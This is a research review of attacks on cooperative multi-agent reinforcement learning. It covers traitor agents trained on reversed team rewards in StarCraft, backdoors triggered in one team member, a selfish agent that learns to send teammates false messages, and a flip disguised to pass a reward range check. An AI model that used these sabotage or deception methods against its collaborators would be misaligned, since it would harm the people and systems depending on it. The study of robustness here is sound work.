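The two attacks affect success equally in all three games. The simplest explanation for the failures is that the group needed all its members and had lost one.

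The Escape Room gives a hostile agent few ways to do harm, so this doesn't show that reversal is harmless. The agent can't hold the door shut or push a teammate away from the lever. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a two-player cooperative game in which one player has an action that leaves the other with −1, whatever the other does. An agent trained to minimise its partner's reward always chooses that action, even though it also hurts the agent's own interests in the original game, which the paper calls self-sabotage. In a game with such an action, a reversed agent could do far more damage than an idle one, and learning by its partner wouldn't help.

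Success rates may also miss a difference between idle and flipped agents, even in the Escape Room. In ER(2,1), an idle agent and a flipped agent that walks back and forth for five steps both count as failures to escape. The idle agent leaves the total reward at zero, while the flipped agent lowers it to −5, measured by the original rewards.

For the same reason, the group in ER(4,2) can succeed and still lose reward. *PIMbot* reports that the agents still reach the optimal total reward. But if two agents can leave together, as Yang and colleagues' description allows, a full team can earn 18 and a team with one idle member only 8. The group would then still escape every time, but with less than half the reward.

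### Ignoring payments and faking them

Other changes to the payment system can help the team learn faster. In a test called "Partial Communication", one agent still pays the others but ignores the payments it receives and learns only from the game. The team then reached its best result after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 in ER(2,1), and after 10,500 instead of 14,000 in ER(4,2).

The 2026 version attributes the speed-up to stability. When every agent adjusts to everyone else's payments, they can spend a long time reacting to each other. An agent that ignores payments gives the rest something fixed to adapt to. The paper describes the speed-up as consistent in games with enough redundancy, although the larger gain came in ER(2,1), which has none. The division of roles may also have contributed. An agent that nobody can pay has no reason to pull the lever, so the group no longer has to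 work out which agent will wait for the door.

The benefit doesn't carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent that ignored payments got the most it could for itself but the pair didn't reach the best joint result. Yang and colleagues had found something similar when they paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner that couldn't pay. The LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate and then defected, and their joint reward was near −3 instead of −2.

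Refusing payments can also stop cooperation altogether. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) cut the reward for leaving in ER(2,1) from 10 to 1.1 and let both agents reject payments. Without the option to reject, one agent kept pulling the lever at a loss after its partner had stopped paying. Adding the option ended the exploitation, but both agents stayed at the start and earned nothing.

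The lower reward may explain much of the contrast with *PIMbot*. The agent at the lever needs at least 1 to break even, and its partner gains only 1.1 by leaving, so the two have 0.1 to share, compared with 9 in the original game. *PIMbot* also lets only one agent ignore payments, which leaves the other available for the lever, whereas either of Chelărescu's agents could refuse to take it.

*PIMbot* also tests an attack on the teammates' rewards, in which one agent sends every teammate a constant payment of 50, five times the largest reward in the game. The group sometimes succeeded during its first 1,800 episodes, when the agents were exploring, but its success rate ended near zero. *PIMbot* argues that a constant payment outweighs all other rewards and leaves the recipients with nothing to learn from. The rules of the game suggest another reason, which is that the payment rewards the teammates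 for not escaping. An agent that stays in the room for all five steps collects 250 in payments, while one that leaves on the first step gets 60.

### The adaptive attack

The most severe results in the 2026 version come from a different attack, which combines two objectives. The first is to widen the gap between the attacker's return and its teammates' average return, with a penalty for the payments the attacker sends. The second is to raise or lower the group's total return, as the attacker chooses. In its disruptive mode, it tries to lower the total. At each update, the attacker weights the gradients of the two objectives to find a step that improves both.

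This differs from a reward flip, and in the prisoner's dilemma the two have opposite effects. Defecting there always lowers the joint payoff and leaves the attacker ahead of a cooperating partner or level with a defecting one. Both objectives therefore favour defection, whereas an agent with only its own game reward flipped cooperates.

The experimenters first used the adaptive attack on LIO agents. In the Escape Room, it raised the attacker's reward above its teammates', whose rewards fell or became more erratic. In the prisoner's dilemma, the success rate barely changed, and *PIMbot* describes all the agents' rewards as near zero. This is hard to interpret because the payoffs in this game always average between −1 and −2 per agent. The plotted rewards may include payments, or "near zero" may be imprecise. In the stag hunt, LIO agents gradually learned to hunt together over 5,000 episodes,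 but with the attacker present their success rate fell towards zero.

The other target was a team of Reciprocators, which Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) introduced in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. These agents don't pay each other. Each keeps a running balance of favours and injuries. To update it, a Reciprocator estimates how much another agent's action raised or lowered its own expected return, compared with what that agent usually does. It adds this amount to the balance and subtracts its own effect on the other agent, calculated in the same way. At each step it then gives itself an extra reward:

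$$\text{extra reward} = \text{balance so far} \times \text{effect of its action on the other agent}.$$

The balance is positive if the other agent has helped the Reciprocator and negative if the other agent has harmed it. The Reciprocator gains by returning the help or harm, so the other agent should learn that cooperation is in its interest.

The Reciprocator worked well against selfish opponents. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients, two ordinary learners earned −1.98 each, close to mutual defection. When a Reciprocator played an ordinary learner, it earned −1.03 and its partner earned −1.06, close to mutual cooperation. The opponent that exploited the Reciprocator most had trained beforehand on many simulated matches, but it earned only slightly more than the Reciprocator, −0.98 compared with −1.06.

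The adaptive attacker was much more damaging. *PIMbot* gives these approximate success rates:

| Game played by Reciprocators | Without an attacker | With the adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2 to 4 agents | about 90% | below 10% |
| Stag hunt, 2 to 4 agents | 80 to 90% | near zero |
| ER(4,3) | above 80% | near zero |
| ER(4,2) | above 80% | below 30% |

The attacker's objective helps explain the collapse in the prisoner's dilemma. A Reciprocator punishes other agents by lowering their returns, which deters them only if their objective is to get high returns. When it retaliates by defecting, it closes the payoff gap between itself and the attacker, but it also lowers the joint payoff, which is part of the attacker's objective. Punishment is therefore much less effective, as it was when tit-for-tat played against a flipped opponent.

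The stag hunt result is ambiguous. *PIMbot* calculates success by dividing an agent's game reward by 5, the value of a stag. If all the agents had caught hares instead, each would have earned 1 and the success rate would have been 20%. A rate near zero means either that the measure left out hares or that loyal agents kept hunting stag with no chance of catching one. In the second case, they failed to adapt even though they were still learning and hare was the better choice.

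ER(4,2) is the most interesting case, because the group solved it under both the plain flip and the idle agent. Under the rules, three loyal agents can still escape without the fourth, so the fall to below 30% suggests that the adaptive attacker disrupted what its teammates learned as well as withholding its help. But the successful groups used LIO and the failing one used Reciprocators, so the learning algorithm changed along with the attack. *PIMbot* doesn't describe a test of an idle agent among Reciprocators, which would show how much of the fall came from losing a member. It also doesn't explain how the payment part of the attack works in a team whose members don't pay each other.

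The robots in these experiments are simulated. The Escape Room runs in Gazebo, a physics simulator, with models of TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The 2026 version also ran the learning networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, while another machine simulated the environment. The adaptive attack caused more frequent bursts of processor use and slightly higher temperatures on the Jetson, but did not overload it. An attacker could therefore run the method on modest hardware, but the test did not examine how physical robots would respond.

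### Whether cooperation returns

To test whether a team can recover, experimenters must let cooperation form before they alter one agent. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) did this in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, though with a selfish reward instead of a reversed one. They trained teams of 6 or 16 agents to maximise their total reward and to exchange messages whose content the agents learned themselves. They then retrained one agent to maximise only its own reward while they froze its teammates. Finally, they let the teammates resume learning.

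The agents had three tasks. In two of them, an agent earned a reward for each cell it was the first to visit, either across the whole map or in one half of it. In the third, each agent earned a reward for every step it spent at its own goal. The table gives the average return of the cooperative agents at each stage.

| Task | Before the change | One agent selfish, teammates frozen | After teammates relearned | Share of the loss recovered |
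|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the whole map | 67.1 | 45.6 | 60.8 | 71% |
| Covering half the map | 52.9 | 34.8 | 50.8 | 88% |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 8.9 | 27.1 | 90% |

Most of the damage came through messages. The selfish agent learned to send false information, for example about which cells it had covered, and its teammates relied on that information. When the experimenters stopped the selfish agent from communicating, the frozen teammates' returns were 58.6, 47.5 and 28.0, much closer to the original levels. Once the teammates could learn again, they adapted to the false messages and the selfish agent lost its advantage. Its return in the first task fell from 103.7 to 32.9, about half its average as a cooperator.

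Cooperation can therefore largely return when teammates keep learning. But the test was fairly easy, because the selfish agent appears to have stopped learning while its teammates adapted. A selfish agent that kept learning might have found new ways to mislead them. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave joint learning to future work.

The results also don't transfer directly to a flipped reward, which could do more or less harm than a selfish one, depending on the task. In the coverage tasks, the selfish agent competed with its teammates for a limited number of new cells. An agent with its own reward flipped would avoid new cells and leave more of them for the others. In the third task, only one agent can occupy a cell at a time, so an agent trained to minimise the team's total reward could stand on a teammate's goal, and the others couldn't move it even if they learned to ignore its messages.

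Zhou and colleagues observed cooperation breaking down and returning without any attacker. When a Reciprocator played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with an ordinary learner, it first taught its partner to cooperate. As the partner's actions came to match what the Reciprocator expected, the extra reward for reciprocating shrank. The Reciprocator then began to exploit its partner, which defected more often in response. This restored the extra reward, and both agents cooperated again until the cycle repeated. The Reciprocator's effective reward changed after cooperation had formed, and cooperation recovered because that change reversed itself, which a permanent flip would not do.

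Teammates seem to cope better with an opponent if they trained with one that was also learning. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained cooperative agents with a free-rider, then measured how much a new free-rider trained against them could take. A score near 1 means that free-riding brings almost no advantage. Agents trained with a learning free-rider scored about 1.2 to 1.5, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for those trained with a fixed one. Unlike a reversed agent, though, a free-rider benefits when the group does well, because its aim is a larger share of what the group produces.

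Some learned cooperation is fragile even when a change to the rewards leaves every agent's preferences intact. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) rescaled the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma for both players without changing the order of the outcomes. LIO agents that had cooperated under the original payoffs did much worse under the new ones, because the size of their incentives was tied to the original scale. The failures in *PIMbot* may therefore be partly due to LIO itself. Altmann and colleagues' own method, in which agents adjust their rewards according to the differences between them, maintained cooperation when the rewards changed. However, their analysis assumes that every agent's rewards change in the same way and that the order of the outcomes is preserved, and flipping one agent's reward violates both assumptions.

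## Experiments in which the teammates are frozen

An agent can learn to minimise the team reward more easily when its teammates have stopped learning, because they can't correct any weakness it finds in their policies. In the computer game StarCraft, the usual test bed, one such agent can make a team that normally wins almost every battle lose nearly all of them. However, the two studies that also tried random actions found that these did almost as much damage. Much of the damage may therefore come from losing a reliable teammate, regardless of the reward the altered agent learned from.

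### How frozen teammates come to act differently

The altered agent affects frozen teammates only through what they observe, and the effect builds up in a loop:

1. The altered agent takes an action it would not normally take.
2. The environment moves to a different state.
3. The teammates observe the new state, and their unchanged policies choose actions for it.
4. Those actions change the next state for everyone, including teammates that cannot see the altered agent.

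The new state may be unlike anything the teammates saw in training. In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues describe this as pushing the teammates' networks "off distribution". In a battle game, for example, agents see many dead allies during training but rarely a healthy ally that does not fight.

Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this kind of spread by running the same time step twice in a simulator. In one run the altered agent $k$ acts normally, and teammate $i$ then observes $o_{i,t+1}$. In the other it takes its hostile action, and teammate $i$ observes $\hat o_{i,t+1}$. The measure is the number of teammates whose next action differs between the two runs:

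$$I_t = \sum_{i \ne k} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi_i(\hat o_{i,t+1}) \ne \pi_i(o_{i,t+1})\big].$$

Teammates can also fail because they don't change their behavior. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, two agents must stop an opponent from working out which of two landmarks is the target, so they cover both. When the altered agent left the decoy, its teammate stayed on the target and revealed it, although the opponent did not always take advantage.

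### A traitor in StarCraft

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of test battles, each agent controls one soldier and sees only what is near that soldier. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Each side has three marines in the battle called 3m, eight in 8m and eleven in 11m. In 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range.

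*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, whose tests are called MARLSafe, started with teams that beat the hardest built-in opponent almost every time. In the action test, the "traitor" among the frozen teammates was rewarded when allies were hurt or killed and when the team lost the battle, and penalized when enemies were hurt and when the team won. Like its teammates, it had only its own observations. Each result covers 32 battles.

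| Battle | Algorithm | Wins before | Wins with traitor | Team reward before | Team reward with traitor | Enemies killed with traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 97% | 0% | 19.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 of 5 |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% | 0% | 20.0 | 11.6 | 2.1 of 5 |
| 11m | QMIX | 100% | 6% | 20.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 of 11 |
| 11m | MAPPO | 100% | 0% | 20.0 | 10.5 | 6.3 of 11 |

The win rate collapses while the team reward only halves, because the benchmark also rewards damage to the enemy, even when the team loses.

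The traitor hid behind its teammates while they attacked. Once they were dead, it walked forward and let the enemy kill it, which completed the defeat it was rewarded for.

The experimenters did not test an idle or random agent, but they argue that the traitor does more than withhold its help. Trained teams of ten marines almost always beat eleven enemies in a standard battle, so the ten loyal marines should be able to win without the traitor, yet they nearly always lost. But the winning teams had trained as teams of ten, while the loyal marines in 11m had trained with an eleventh that fought. They might have lost just as often if the traitor had stood still.

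### Random actions do most of the damage

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) provide a better comparison in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They attacked one Stalker in a QMIX team playing 2s3z. Their full attack changed what the Stalker observed, but they first controlled its actions directly to find which choices hurt the team most. They ran 500 battles for each way of choosing its actions.

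| How the altered Stalker chose its actions | Average team reward | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action its own network rated worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| A policy trained to minimise the team reward | 9.39 | 0% |

Random actions lowered the team's reward by 8.90 points, which is 84% of the loss caused by the trained policy. Training on the reversed reward added only 1.71 points to that loss. In the same battle, the MARLSafe traitor left a similar team with a reward of 10.1, about one point less than the team here earned under random actions.

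The row for the worst-rated action shows the closest thing to an idle agent in any of these studies. A Stalker that chose its worst-rated action walked out of the enemy's sight and survived there until the battle ended. The policy trained on the reversed reward also hid at first, but it came back when the team was almost beaten so that the enemy could kill it too. It sometimes lured teammates along as well. With this policy, the team earned just over one point less than with the Stalker that stayed hidden, but Lin and colleagues did not separate the effects of these behaviours.

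Liu and colleagues compared four attacks on one agent and varied the share of time steps on which the agent departed from its normal policy. The "random" attack chose those steps at random and took its actions from a randomised policy. The "timed" attack acted when the agent strongly preferred one action, and was designed to lower that agent's own reward. The "counterfactual" attack was designed to change the teammates' actions as much as possible. Only the "zero-sum" attack corresponds to a flip, because it learned from the negative of the team reward.

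They tested these attacks on a QMIX team in 3m and on teams trained with MADDPG in two tasks. In one task, cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. The table gives results for an attacker with full knowledge of the team.

| Attack | Landmarks covered, attack on 25% of steps | Landmarks covered, attack on every step | Wins in 3m, attack on 25% of steps | Wins in 3m, attack on every step |
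|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61 | 1.61 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Random | 1.31 | 0.50 | 32% | 0% |
| Timed | 1.31 | 0.56 | 18% | 0% |
| Counterfactual | 1.01 | 0.49 | 19% | 0% |
| Zero-sum | 1.10 | 0.57 | 21% | 0% |

A reversed reward helps the attacker when it can act on only a quarter of the steps, because the agent learns how to use those steps. When the attacker could act on every step, random behaviour was at least as harmful. In the deception task with two landmarks, the zero-sum and counterfactual attacks reduced the team reward least.

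A true best response under the reversed reward must do at least as much harm, measured by that reward, as random actions. The zero-sum agent must therefore have fallen short of a best response or minimised something slightly different from the team reward. This may be partly because it learned from an estimate of the team reward that Liu and colleagues inferred from watching the agents.

Liu and colleagues report that their attacks cut the team reward by 33% to 89.6%. Both figures come from the timed attack, the first in cooperative navigation and the second in StarCraft, so they don't measure the effect of reversing the team reward.

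The landmark counts are evidence that the damage spread to the teammates. An agent can cover only one landmark at a time unless two landmarks overlap, so losing the altered agent's coverage alone would have lowered the average by at most 1, from 1.61 to 0.61. All four attacks lowered it further, even the one in which the altered agent behaved randomly, so the teammates must have covered less than before. In some episodes of the counterfactual attack, the altered agent left its landmark just before a teammate reached another one. The teammate then stopped between the two empty landmarks and stayed there. Agents in this task can also get in each other's way, so confusion may not explain the whole loss.

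### Paying the agent to steer its teammates

The 2024 paper by Yu and colleagues reversed one agent's copy of the team reward while its teammates stayed frozen. The agent behaved normally until the attacker switched on its hostile behaviour, which lasted 20 steps. During those steps it received

$$R_{\max} + R_{\min} - R_t$$

in place of the team reward $R_t$. This is a flip plus a constant that keeps the reward within its original range, so the range check that would catch some plain flips would miss it.

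In other experiments, the agent also received a reward for each teammate whose next action it changed, as measured by $I_t$, and the two rewards were mixed in different proportions. The win rates below are for the battle 8m and are calculated from the reported relative falls. VDN, an algorithm similar to QMIX, adds up the agents' separate value estimates.

| What the altered agent learned from | Wins, VDN | Wins, QMIX |
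|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96% | 97% |
| Reversed team reward only | 20% | 30% |
| 80% reversed reward, 20% changing teammates' actions | 9% | 17% |
| Half of each | 8% | 9% |
| 20% reversed reward, 80% changing teammates' actions | 30% | 29% |
| Changing teammates' actions only | 83% | 86% |

An agent rewarded only for changing its teammates' actions hardly hurt the team, because many changes are harmless and that reward doesn't favour the damaging ones. A mixture of this reward and the reversed reward hurt the team most, with the reversed reward accounting for most of the damage.

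The mixture's benefit seems odd at first, since the reversed reward already matches the attacker's aim. One likely reason is that the agent learned imperfectly, and the extra reward gave it quicker feedback than waiting for the team to lose. Another is that the reversal lasted only 20 steps. After that the agent earned the ordinary team reward again, so it was still rewarded for a victory late in the battle.

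In the battle Yu and colleagues describe, the altered marine moved away from the fighting but stayed within its teammates' sight. Two teammates moved to worse positions or stopped shooting, which left the others exposed. The team also stopped focusing its fire to kill one enemy at a time. All the marines died, whereas four survived a normal battle. Yu and colleagues did not run the same battle with a marine that walked away and did nothing, so we can't tell how much of the confusion depended on the hostile training.

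*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) makes the steering more specific. The altered agent is rewarded for harming the team, and also when its teammates' predicted next actions are close to target actions. A second agent learns to choose a target for each teammate based on how much harm results.

Rewarding the altered agent for mutual information, a common measure of influence, often made the attack weaker than giving no reward for influence. Mutual information is high when the altered agent's action and a teammate's next action predict each other, so the agent can raise it by adapting to its teammates without changing their behaviour. The 2023 method therefore leaves out the part of the measure that rewards such adaptation.

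Flipping one agent's reward did more harm than three earlier attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the 12 tasks were StarCraft battles, and in the other six each agent controlled some of the joints of a single robot. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the altered agent split its teammates into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. The first group met the full enemy force alone, and the marines scattered their fire over several targets.

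The experimenters then ran the trained policies on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. In ten runs with each method, their attack was the only one that sometimes drew a robot away after it had joined the group. Such evidence from physical machines is rare, although all the learning took place in simulation.

Every attack failed on a simulated four-legged robot, although one attack succeeded on a simulated swimmer in which the altered agent controlled the same number of joints. The experimenters suggest that the altered agent's joints may matter little in the four-legged robot, or that its teammates may respond little to what it does. In 3m, all the methods eventually did the same amount of harm, so steering the teammates did no additional harm.

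The study compares its method only with other attacks, not with an idle or random agent. It scores the attacks by the altered agent's own reward, which in StarCraft includes the loss of allies. In a StarCraft battle, agents trained on that reward scored higher than agents trained on a plain flip, the exact negative of the team reward. This is weak evidence that a plain flip does less damage, because the first group trained on the reward used for scoring.

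### What happens after the attack stops

*BLAST* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2024 work but no longer reversed the team reward. During the hostile phase, the altered agent earned more reward the closer its teammates' observations came to those recorded at the team's worst moment. It still earned the same reward for changing its teammates' actions.

With both payments, VDN and QMIX teams won at most 5% of battles in 8m and 2s3z and none in 3m. MAPPO teams did slightly better, winning between 13% and 18%. The MARLSafe paper had suggested, based on two victories in 32 battles, that QMIX might resist a traitor better than MAPPO. Team reward fell most in 3m, where VDN and QMIX teams kept less than 3 points out of about 20, compared with about 10 in the larger battles. The altered agent is a third of the team in 3m, so the largest drop would also be expected there if the agent had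 merely stopped fighting.

Replacing the reversed team reward made only a fairly small difference. Without the bonus for changing actions, the new reward cut the win rate of VDN teams in 8m by 84%, compared with 79% for the reversed reward in the earlier paper.

Pursuit, a game in which eight agents chase ten targets across a grid, gives the most direct view of how harm reaches individual teammates. An agent earns 5 for helping to surround a target and loses 0.01 on every step. Each agent's reward is visible separately, and *BLAST* compares a normal episode with an attacked one that starts from the same random seed. The teammates' rewards were unaffected before the attack, but during its 40 steps every teammate earned less than in the normal episode.

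Most of the teammates' rewards stayed low for a while after the altered agent had gone back to normal. Yu and colleagues explain that the altered agent had led some of its teammates away from the remaining targets, and they needed time to get back. The networks also have a memory of earlier observations, which could prolong the effect. Either way, the teammates have nothing to relearn, so their recovery is resilience in Li and colleagues' sense.

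The comparison covers only one pair of episodes. It also has no control with an idle agent, and seven pursuers would probably catch targets more slowly than eight even if nobody misled them.

### Whether the group reaches another equilibrium

All these studies measure rewards, wins or how well the team did its task, not the distance from an equilibrium. The altered agent approximates a best response to its teammates, but the teammates' policies are best responses to the policy that agent had before it was altered. The combined policies are therefore usually not an equilibrium of the original game or of the altered one.

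To check, experimenters would have to fix the altered agent's policy and retrain one teammate at a time to see how much each could gain alone. The minority-influence study did something similar, but retrained all the teammates together against a fixed altered agent. Measured by the altered agent's score, retraining undid about 24% of the damage in a StarCraft battle and 62% in a simulated running robot. The frozen teammates could clearly have done better as a group, but as the three-agent button game showed, that doesn't prove that any of them could have improved alone.

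The same study suggests that the teammates did not struggle for lack of information. A classifier trained on 200 battles, half of them with a simpler attack, recognised the new attack with at least 95% accuracy from the third time step. The classifier received the whole team's observations, so a single soldier would have had less information. But even a soldier that could detect that something was wrong had not been trained to respond to it.

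### What the attacker needs to know and control

An attacker can also get this effect by changing what an agent observes instead of controlling its actions. Lin and colleagues changed the altered Stalker's observations just enough to make it pick the action that their hostile policy recommended. This lowered the team reward by 10.62, compared with 10.65 under direct control. The changes were spread over 96 numbers, each between −1 and 1, and totaled 8.3 per step on average. However, the attacker needed access to the Stalker's network to calculate them.

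To test how much such knowledge helps the attacker, Liu and colleagues repeated their attacks without access to the agents' policies or rewards, which the attacker had to infer by watching the team. When a quarter of the steps included a hostile action, the 3m team won 53% of battles under the zero-sum attack, compared with 21% when the attacker had full knowledge. When every step included one, the team won no battles in either case. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because the win rate under the random attack also rose, from 32% to 47.5%, even though that attack should depend much less on what the attacker knows.

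Andam and colleagues study much weaker attackers, which can make small changes to the observations of deployed agents but never see actions, rewards or policies. They therefore can't train anything on a reversed reward. One version records what the agents observe and learns to predict each agent's observation from the others'. It then makes the changes that most increase the error in those predictions, so that the agents' observations are no longer consistent with one another. About 1,000 recorded steps were enough. A second version records nothing and shifts each agent's observation in a different direction, following a fixed mathematical pattern.

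Both versions reduced the team's return across many of the 22 tasks, which came from StarCraft, level-based foraging and a simulated warehouse. In StarCraft, the version with recorded observations did consistent damage, while the version without them did little more damage than the random noise used for comparison in several battles. In foraging and the warehouse, the version without recorded observations often did as much damage as the other or more, especially when agents saw little of their surroundings and their observations were hard to predict from one another.

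These attackers usually altered every agent's observations. The version with recorded observations remained strong when it targeted at least half the team, still far more than the single agent Lin and colleagues needed. An attacker with less knowledge may have to target more of the team.

Team performance fell most in foraging tasks where all the agents had to surround an item to collect it. In one of these tasks, episodes became up to 227% longer. Andam and colleagues point out that delay can be a more realistic goal for a weak attacker than failure, and that most studies overlook delay because they report only the return.

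## Flipping rewards during training

Reversing a tenth of the rewards during training stopped StarCraft teams from winning any battles. But every agent learned from those rewards, so the whole team was pursuing the wrong goal. The result is therefore poor evidence about a team in which one agent's reward changes after deployment, when its teammates have already learned to cooperate.

### The MARLSafe reward test

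The experiment comes from *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the StarCraft traitor. The experimenters trained QMIX and MAPPO teams on the battles 2s3z and 11m. In each training episode, they found the threshold $r_{\text{thresh}}$ that separates the largest 10% of rewards from the rest, and replaced each reward $r$ with

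$$\nu(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } r \le r_{\text{thresh}}, \\ -r & \text{if } r > r_{\text{thresh}}. \end{cases}$$

The teams trained with one agent's reward flipped, so they had no existing cooperative equilibrium to leave. The table gives averages over 32 battles per team.

| Battle | Algorithm | Wins | Team reward | Own units lost | Enemies killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 0% | 5.32 | 4.41 of 5 | 0.06 of 5 |
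| 2s3z | MAPPO | 0% | 0.00 | 3.72 of 5 | 0.00 of 5 |
| 11m | QMIX | 0% | 0.00 | 2.09 of 11 | 0.00 of 11 |
| 11m | MAPPO | 0% | 5.89 | 11.00 of 11 | 0.16 of 11 |

Teams trained on the true rewards won almost every battle and earned rewards of 19.7 to 20. The experimenters report that the tampered teams fled from the enemy and that some battles ran out of time without a winner. The QMIX team in 11m fits this description best because it lost only about two marines per battle, but the MAPPO team in 11m lost every marine in every battle, which is hard to reconcile with fleeing.

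### Why the agents stopped fighting

The MARLSafe paper gives two reasons for the fleeing. First, the flip turns the largest rewards, which come from hurting the enemy, into penalties, while losing an ally is still penalized. Second, dead agents can't earn any reward.

The scores seem inconsistent with a penalty for dying. The MAPPO team in 2s3z lost most of its units and still scored 0.00, though a penalty should have made its score negative. Yu and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, list no penalty either. They say a team earns points for damage, 10 more for each kill and 200 for winning, and gets 0 for losing all its units.

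Without a penalty, a team that hurts nobody scores zero whether it runs away or stands still and dies. Fleeing reliably avoids the reversed rewards, because agents out of range can't hurt anyone, but the agents gain nothing by surviving. This would explain why the losses vary so much between teams. Zero is also the lowest score the benchmark allows, so flipping every reward instead of a tenth of them could not have lowered the scores of the two teams already at zero.

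The MAPPO team in 11m seems to have learned instead to wound enemies without killing them. It earned 5.89 with almost no kills, so nearly all of that reward must have come from damage. Each of the 11 enemy marines has 45 health points, so a perfect victory is worth 495 points for damage, 110 for kills and 200 for winning. The benchmark scales this total of 805 to 20, so 5.89 corresponds to nearly half of the enemy's total health.

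The altered reward may favour wounding over killing. If the largest tenth of the rewards in a perfect victory add up to $x$, the team learns from a total of $20 - 2x$. A team that earns 5.89 in small, even amounts keeps at least four-fifths of it, or 4.7. Winning therefore earns less than wounding whenever $x$ exceeds about 7.6, and the bonus for winning already accounts for 5 of that. But a badly trained team that scattered its fire could produce the same numbers, and the experimenters don't describe this team's battles separately.

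This arithmetic also makes "10%" a misleading measure of the attack's size. The attack always flips the final step's reward, which is at least a quarter of the total reward in a winning battle in 11m.

### A single learner that recovered

The MARLSafe test builds on an earlier attack on a single learning agent. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to protect a critical server in a simulated network of 32 machines. An intruder already controlled three of the machines. The agent could isolate machines, reconnect them or move the server.

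The learner was a neural version of Q-learning that trains on batches of stored experiences. In each batch, the attacker looked for experiences where reversing the reward would increase the learner's prediction error. Among these, it flipped the rewards to which that error was most sensitive. It altered one to five experiences per batch and at most 5% overall.

Han and colleagues found that flipping rewards increased the learner's errors and made training take longer, sometimes much longer, but the agent still learned the best defence, which kept 21 machines safe and connected. This result is milder than the MARLSafe paper suggests when it cites their work as showing that flipping 5% of experiences can destroy training. Falsifying the agent's observations did far more harm. When the attacker could misreport the state of any two machines at each step, the agent saved only 3.3 machines on average.

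The two flips differ in which rewards they reverse, which probably matters more than the difference between 5% and 10%. Suppose an attacker flips every reward with the same probability $p$, regardless of what the agent did. The average reward for each action becomes

$$(1-p)\,r + p\,(-r) = (1-2p)\,r.$$

At $p = 0.05$, the expected reward is $0.9r$. Random flipping shrinks every expected reward by the same factor, so the best policy remains the best until $p$ reaches one half. Han and colleagues' attacker instead chose which rewards to flip based on the learner's errors, which move from one experience to another as the learner improves. The MARLSafe flip reverses the rewards for the same events in every episode. If a kill or a victory always falls in the largest tenth of rewards, the agents never receive its true reward.

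*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes another selective flip, this time against a controller for a panel that reflects radio signals. The attacker reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the controller's recent average is high. In principle, this should hold performance down without driving it to its minimum, because the controller receives its true rewards again once it does badly enough.

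### Tampering with one agent's training

A "backdoor" attack alters an agent's training so that it behaves normally until a chosen situation arises. Several of these attacks target one member of a team. Yu and colleagues compare 13 backdoor attacks, including their own, and six of them reverse the reward. Most of the 13 target a single learner with no teammates.

One4All, by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), targets one member of a cooperative team. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the attacker gives that agent the maximum reward for a particular action instead of reversing its reward. The agent takes that action when the distance between agents meets a set condition, and the team then fails its task. This poisons one agent's reward, but the agent learns to perform a prescribed action rather than to make the team do badly in general. A 2022 attack by Chen, Qiu and Zhang is closer to a flip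 because it reverses one agent's reward, but it also needs an extra network to determine when the agent turns hostile.

The clearest evidence on reversing the reward during one agent's training comes from a 2024 experiment by Yu and colleagues. The reversed reward alone cut the team's wins by more than two-thirds. The attacker reversed it in about 5% of the training episodes. In ordinary battles, the team's final win rate was within 4% of its original level.

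That is also about 5%, yet the effect is much stronger than in the network-defence experiment because a recognisable situation precedes each reversal. The agent therefore learns one policy for that situation and another for the rest of the battle. If the same reversals came without warning, they would tend to average out with the true rewards.

This experiment took place during training only in the sense that the altered agent was learning, since its teammates were frozen.

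Altering one agent while the whole team learns is harder with the algorithms in these tests. QMIX trains on a single team reward, so the attacker has no separate reward to flip. Its agents also share one network, as the MARLSafe paper notes, and Yu and colleagues had to retrain a separate copy for the altered agent. If three or more agents instead each supplied their own copy of the reward to a shared network, flipping one copy would only shrink the average, as it did with the consensus step. The flip would do little unless the network received each agent's identity as an input and could learn a separate policy for the altered one.

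### Everyone's reward or one agent's

When an attacker flips the whole team's reward, the agents still share a goal, so they cooperate towards the worst result they can produce together. If the attacker flips only one agent's reward, its teammates still pursue the right goal and may limit the damage.

Let $U(x,y)$ be the true team return when the altered agent uses policy $x$ and its teammates use the joint policy $y$, with $\bar y$ as their original policy. If all the agents learn perfectly, then

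$$\min_{x,y} U(x,y) \;\le\; \min_x U(x,\bar y).$$

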